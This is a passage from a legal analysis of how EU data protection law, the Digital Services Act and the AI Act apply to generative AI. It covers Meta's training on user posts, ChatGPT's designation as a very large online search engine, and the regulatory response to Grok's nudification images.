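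The EDPB's opinion left out special category data, automated decisions, data protection impact assessments, data protection by design, and whether a company may reuse data for a new purpose. Reuse is central to Meta's case because people posted on Facebook to communicate with others, not to supply training data. The omission of special category data is a bigger gap. The EDPB did recall the Court of Justice's ruling in Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023) that, if a company collects a mixed data set in bulk and cannot separate the items, one sensitive item makes the ban on processing such data apply to the whole set, unless an exception applies. Any large collection of social media posts will contain sensitive items, so a developer could pass every step of the legitimate interest test and still break the GDPR.

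### Meta tries again

On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that it would soon start training on adults' public posts and comments and on their conversations with its AI assistant. The Data Protection Commission reviewed the new plan, consulted the other authorities and made recommendations. On 21 May it listed what Meta had changed:

- it had notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and given them more time to respond;
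- it had made the objection form easier to use, available in the apps and across Europe, and kept it open for more than a year;
- it had told users that they could keep their posts out of the training by making them private;
- it had updated its measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and filter the model's outputs;
- it had revised its risk assessments, including one on whether the new use was compatible with the original purpose.

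Only some of these are extra safeguards by the EDPB's standard, because the GDPR already requires companies to inform people and to assess high risks. The DPC did not declare the training lawful. It required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working, and said it would continue to monitor the company.

### The Cologne judgment

The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen applied for an injunction on 12 May. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day (15 UKl 2/25). Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges made only a summary assessment.

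The court accepted legitimate interest as Meta's legal basis. It held that the processing was necessary because training requires large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, and no less intrusive method would work equally well. In the balancing test, it gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and that users could object or make their posts private.

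Pesch calls the reasoning "fundamentally flawed", mainly because the judges did not examine what Meta would use the model for. The judgment does not mention Llama, Meta's general-purpose model, which other companies can build into their products. She argues that a court cannot weigh the risks without knowing how the model will be used, and that developers should first study those risks by training and testing models purely for research. She also points out that objecting offers only partial protection, because people who do not use Facebook or Instagram cannot object to posts about them, and Meta says it may still train on what others publicly post about a user who has objected.

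The objection about other people's posts is stronger, because an opt-out for account holders does little for the people they write about. The court can partly answer the first objection, since it had to decide quickly, the EDPB had accepted that legitimate interest could be a legal basis, and the lead authority had not stopped the plan.

noyb makes a broader objection, that Meta should have asked users for consent instead of relying on its own interests. As a general rule this is hard to square with the EDPB's opinion, which confirms that the GDPR does not rank consent above other legal bases. noyb was also not a neutral observer. Besides its complaints, it had announced a cease-and-desist letter to Meta on 14 May and was considering a class action.

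The judgment is weakest on sensitive data. According to Pesch, the court held that the purpose of the GDPR's ban on processing such data did not require it to apply the stricter conditions to Meta's training. Yet legitimate interest is not among the exceptions to the ban, and the Court of Justice's ruling on mixed data sets weighs against this view. In its 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB gives the Cologne court some support by accepting that a more lenient approach to incidentally collected sensitive data may be possible. But the draft came a year after the judgment, and the EDPB expects developers to take steps to avoid collecting such data.

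The consumer organisation also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. The Act bars them from combining personal data from different core services, such as Facebook and Instagram, unless users consent. The court held that the ban covers only the targeted combination of data about the same user, whereas Meta would put everyone's posts into one pool without building profiles. Pesch objects that the Act's text contains no such limit. In her view, the rule aims to stop the largest platforms from using their stores of data to keep competitors out, and a training set drawn from two social networks could have that effect. The court's reading has some logic, since the training does not create a fuller profile of anyone, but it takes little account of the law's concern with competition.

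Pesch also reports that the judges said at the hearing that the plan would clearly violate this rule, then changed their minds overnight. Her sources are two people who were present, one of whom worked on the plaintiff's side. Their accounts matched, but the official three-page minutes do not record the discussion.

According to the same two sources, the head of Hamburg's data protection authority told the court on 22 May that he no longer believed that language models contain no personal data, and that he would start an emergency procedure to stop Meta in Germany. He dropped the plan on 27 May, the day Meta started training, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European approach.

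A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training. The law firm Spirit Legal represented both SOMI and the consumer organisation in Cologne. On 12 August the court dismissed the application as inadmissible because it was not urgent, without deciding whether the training was lawful. SOMI had known of the plan since April but had waited until 27 June to apply. Pesch objects that an infringement in progress differs from a planned one, and that Meta's information about the training had kept changing.

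### The DPC's approach in 2026

The DPC decided one of noyb's complaints on 16 March 2026, almost two years after noyb filed it. noyb's case page lists the case as "lost" but does not give the DPC's reasons. The result alone does not show that the DPC found the training lawful, since an authority can also reject a complaint on narrower grounds. A parallel complaint that noyb filed with the Norwegian Consumer Council had reached a preliminary draft decision in May 2025, according to noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

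Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) work on AI takes place outside such formal cases, in the voluntary pre-launch talks that it describes in its September 2026 report. This work has grown quickly. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan said the DPC had dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). AI accounted for a quarter of its contacts with companies, and 79% of those AI contacts concerned generative AI. The DPC believes that this approach has significantly improved compliance, and it expects more cases about AI agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Outsiders cannot easily check the DPC's assessment of its own work because they do not see most of the discussions.

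The approach of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can produce clear limits, as its intervention on private messages shows. Besides announcing the companies' change of plan, the DPC stated on 4 December that training AI on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. One reason is that a person writing to a friend is unlikely to know that the friend has given an agent access to the conversation. As Pesch documented, Meta stated on its objection page in September 2025 that it did not train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI. The DPC did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Meta is one of them. It is also unclear whether the commitments cover messages that users share with an AI themselves.

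The Data Protection Commission (DPC) was less definite about special category data. Several companies have promised not to train on such data, and the DPC told them that they may train on it only in full compliance with the GDPR. It did not explain which exception to the GDPR's ban on processing this data could allow that.

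## Generative AI under the Digital Services Act

The GDPR cases against OpenAI and Meta were mainly about how the companies used people's data. The DSA regulates how very large services affect their users and society, even where a company has handled personal data lawfully. Its strictest duties first applied to generative AI features that companies added to search engines and social networks. Since August 2026, these duties have also applied to a standalone chatbot.

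### The yearly cycle of duties

Under Article 34, the provider of a designated service must assess the systemic risks that arise from the service's design, its algorithms and the ways people use or misuse it. The article lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, together with gender-based violence.

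The provider must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The second requirement is important for AI because companies release new models and image tools far more often than once a year.

Article 35 requires the provider of a service to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The provider chooses the measures, but the article suggests several, such as changing the design of the service or testing its algorithms. For deepfakes, it suggests prominently marking realistic but false images, audio and video, and giving users an easy way to flag them. The AI Act supports this by requiring providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format. A social network can read such a mark and show its users a label, although a screenshot may be enough to remove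 the mark. The grace period on the marking requirement for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

An independent auditor then checks the provider's compliance every year at the provider's expense, and the provider publishes its risk assessment and the audit report. The first designated services assessed their risks in August 2023 but did not publish the results until November 2024. Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to internal data if they are independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks. They apply through the DSA regulator in the country where the provider is established.

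The Commission can fine a provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026) gives an idea of what officials look for. The case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated content to impersonate public figures and promote investments. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not sufficiently assess this tactic and did too little to detect the fake accounts behind the advertisements, although the risk remained largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta can still respond. The proceedings began in April 2024, more than two and a half years before the preliminary findings.

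### AI features inside search engines and social networks

The DSA's definitions do not mention generative AI. But a search engine with a built-in chatbot still counts as a search engine under the DSA, and its provider has to assess the chatbot along with the rest of the service.

On 14 March 2024, the Commission sent information requests about generative AI to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked how they were dealing with false answers ("hallucinations"), the viral spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Later that month, it adopted election guidelines ahead of the European Parliament vote in June. These recommended that services label deepfakes clearly, base AI answers about elections on reliable sources where possible, warn users about errors and test their systems for weaknesses before release. The guidelines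 are not binding, but a provider that does not follow them must be able to show that its own measures are equally effective.

The Commission was not satisfied with Microsoft's answer about Bing, so on 17 May 2024 it issued a binding request for internal documents and data on two features, Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer. Microsoft had until 27 May to respond. A company that misses such a deadline risks daily penalties and a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Commission said it suspected a breach, but an information request does not establish one.

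Under this route, the risk duties applied to Copilot because Microsoft had put it in Bing, but not to ChatGPT, which had far more users.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. It had already reported about 120 million in autumn 2025, so user numbers do not explain the Commission's delay.

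Press reports gave different deadlines for compliance. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the deadline at the end of November. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", which matches the period in the DSA. OpenAI's first risk assessment is therefore not yet due. If publication takes as long as it did for the first designated services, the assessment will not be public before 2028.

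It is harder to say whether ChatGPT fits the definition of an online search engine in Article 3(j). The definition covers an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format" in which users can find related information. A traditional search engine returns a list of links, whereas ChatGPT reads some of the pages and writes an answer.

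The wording on format favours the Commission because it does not require links. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that ChatGPT has had a fully integrated search function for some time and that users can set it as their browser's default search engine. They had argued for designation in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. In its transparency reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024, so it would be awkward for the company to argue the opposite now.

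Recital 119 of the AI Act also supports this view. It calls for a technology-neutral reading of the DSA and gives the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, combines the results with its existing knowledge and generates a single output. This closely describes ChatGPT with search. However, a recital in one law cannot change a definition in another, and legislators wrote Recital 119 two years after the DSA.

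The best argument against the designation rests on the word "intermediary". An intermediary transmits or stores information that other people provide, and the DSA protects it from liability for that information on certain conditions. ChatGPT composes its own sentences, and when it invents a criminal record for someone, no third party has provided the information. It also answers many prompts without searching. The Digital Markets Act uses almost the same definition of a search engine but refers to a "digital service", which a chatbot fits more easily. Search Engine Journal reported that, under a July 2026 decision on that law, chatbots that qualify as search engines can obtain search data from Google. A chatbot company may therefore want its product to count as a search engine under the Digital Markets Act but not under the DSA.

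The Commission's reading is better for prompts that trigger a web search. The DSA's preamble lists search engines among intermediary services, and ordinary search engines also generate some text themselves, such as summaries above the links. This does not mean that OpenAI has an intermediary's protection from liability for what ChatGPT generates. The EU courts have not yet ruled on either point.

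### The whole chatbot or only its search function?

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but the figure of 159.1 million counts users of its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users, and they describe the new duties as applying to the search function.

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to ChatGPT every night about feeling hopeless, and the chatbot never searches the web. On a narrow reading, the DSA's risk duties do not cover these conversations, because a service is a search engine only when it searches. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this reading: AI systems may provide search engines "to the extent that" they search websites.

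On a broad reading, OpenAI has to assess the conversations too. Article 34 covers a service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems", and the same model writes the answers whether or not it searches. ChatGPT can also search without being asked, so a single conversation may move in and out of search without the user noticing. The Commission's notice lists risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being among those that the newly designated services must assess. For a chatbot, these risks probably arise more from long personal conversations than from looking things up. But the notice also covers Reddit and Roblox, so the list does not prove that the Commission takes the broad view of ChatGPT.

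A sensible boundary would include everything that shares a model and a conversation window with search, because OpenAI can hardly make the model safe for search and not for the rest. Separate products, such as a coding tool that developers use through their own software, are harder to include. OpenAI will have to set the boundary in its first assessment, and the Commission can challenge it.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

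ChatGPT also runs on models that fall under the AI Act's systemic risk rules, which have different triggers and requirements from the DSA's.

| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | A designated platform or search engine | A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities |
| Trigger | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Capabilities, presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
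| Typical risks | Illegal content, election interference, harm to minors | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation |
| Main duties | Yearly assessment, mitigation, audit, access for researchers | Model evaluation, mitigation, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

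Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplication. If an AI model is embedded in a designated service, the DSA's risk management rules apply, and the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

This works well for some of ChatGPT's risks. If ChatGPT tells Portuguese voters the wrong election date, OpenAI has to deal with the problem under the DSA, and analysing the error again under the AI Act would add little. It works badly if the model can give someone useful help with a biological weapon. That danger comes from what the model can do and exists before the model becomes part of ChatGPT, although OpenAI could argue that the DSA covers it because public security and public health are on the DSA's list. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies,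 whose products may have nothing to do with a designated service. A DSA assessment of ChatGPT is also not designed to find out whether someone could steal the model.

The presumption is also legally weak. It appears only in a recital, and Article 55, which sets the duties for the most capable models, contains no such exception. The Court of Justice has long held that recitals cannot override a law's operative provisions. The recital also covers only "corresponding" duties, and the DSA has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on copyright or on technical documentation for companies that build on a model. OpenAI would be unwise to rely on the recital for more than avoiding repetition, for example by using one study of election misinformation in its documentation for both laws. The Commission enforces both regimes, so it could agree to this without involving another regulator.

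### Grok: one set of images under three laws

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group's estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The group extrapolated that estimate from a sample, and not every sexualised image of a child necessarily meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, but the scale is not in doubt. X restricted the feature in January 2026.

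The Commission opened formal DSA proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. It will examine whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). One issue is whether X should have submitted a separate risk assessment before launching them. The Commission also extended an older investigation into X's recommender system, which selects the posts that users see.

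Vergnolle reports that X did not mention or assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X offers Grok in three variants, and she concludes that each is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have covered them all. Her argument is convincing for the version that replies to posts on X, because its images appeared in the same feeds as other content. It is more open to dispute for a separate app.

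The case was still pending on 3 December 2026. The Commission acted faster in an earlier case. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app TikTok had launched in France and Spain without first assessing the risks of its rewards programme. Within four months, TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. X's case is larger and X may contest it, but ten months is a long time when, as Vergnolle notes, there is little doubt that the content is illegal.

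Under the GDPR, even a fake nude of a recognisable woman is personal data about her. Ireland's DPC opened an inquiry into X's Irish subsidiary on 17 February 2026. It is examining whether the company had a legal basis for processing people's data in this way, built data protection into the feature and carried out an impact assessment first. The inquiry still appears to be open. It is separate from one the DPC began in April 2025 into the use of public posts to train Grok. In November 2026, X confirmed that, after a request from the DPC, it had stopped training AI on information about third parties gathered by its agent, Grok Bot (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026)).

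The AI Act did not specifically prohibit such systems when the scandal broke. The 2026 amendments added two prohibitions to Article 5, and these took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

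The Commission cannot use the ban to punish X or xAI for what Grok did in January, but it can act if Grok still produces such images. Even then, the first prohibition may not apply to images in which a person's intimate parts are covered, such as the many Grok images of women in bikinis. The DSA has no such limit, because it also requires X to assess the harm that legal content may cause to women and to users' well-being.

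Vergnolle questions whether adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. She has a point about X, since the DSA already gave the Commission the powers it needed. But most nudification apps are far too small to be designated under the DSA, and the ban applies to them. It is also easier to prove that a system produces prohibited images than that a risk assessment was inadequate.

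### The EDPB's guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR

The Commission and the DPC are both investigating Grok on X and could reach different views of the same safeguards. The EDPB addresses this kind of overlap in its Guidelines 3/2025, which it adopted in final form on 17 September 2026. The guidelines cover online services in general, so applying them to chatbots requires some inference.

The EDPB notes that meeting some GDPR duties can also mitigate systemic risks under the DSA. Collecting less data and building privacy into a service reduce the risks to fundamental rights that Article 34 of the DSA requires a provider to assess. If OpenAI has to carry out a data protection impact assessment for ChatGPT, it could use much of the same evidence for both assessments, such as tests of whether the chatbot reveals personal details. But the DSA assessment goes to the Commission and has to cover society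 as a whole, while the GDPR assessment concerns the people whose data OpenAI uses.

The guidelines are more specific about recommender systems. Very large services must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The EDPB wants providers to present the options equally and not nudge users towards profiling. While someone uses the version without profiling, the provider should not keep collecting data to profile them. The EDPB also thinks that showing someone particular content may sometimes count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably where it can have serious consequences for the person. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation, companies objected that strict rules would hold back innovation, and the final text clarifies that not all recommender systems pose risks.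 If ChatGPT used a person's past conversations to choose which sources to show them, the same guidance could apply, although it is uncertain whether the DSA treats this as a recommender system.

A regulator must consult another authority when it examines conduct that also falls under that authority's law. According to the EDPB, this duty extends to data protection authorities that have no formal role under the DSA. One reason is the rule against punishing a company twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice held in bpost (2022) that two authorities may fine a company for the same facts if the laws pursue different aims, the authorities coordinate closely and the total penalty is proportionate. The Commission and the DPC could therefore both fine X over Grok, but X would have a ground for appeal if they had acted without coordinating.

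The guidelines do not cover researchers' access to data under Article 40, which the EDPB will address separately. This omission matters more for ChatGPT than for a social network, where many posts are public. Researchers studying how a chatbot treats vulnerable users would need to see private conversations, which often contain health data and other sensitive information.
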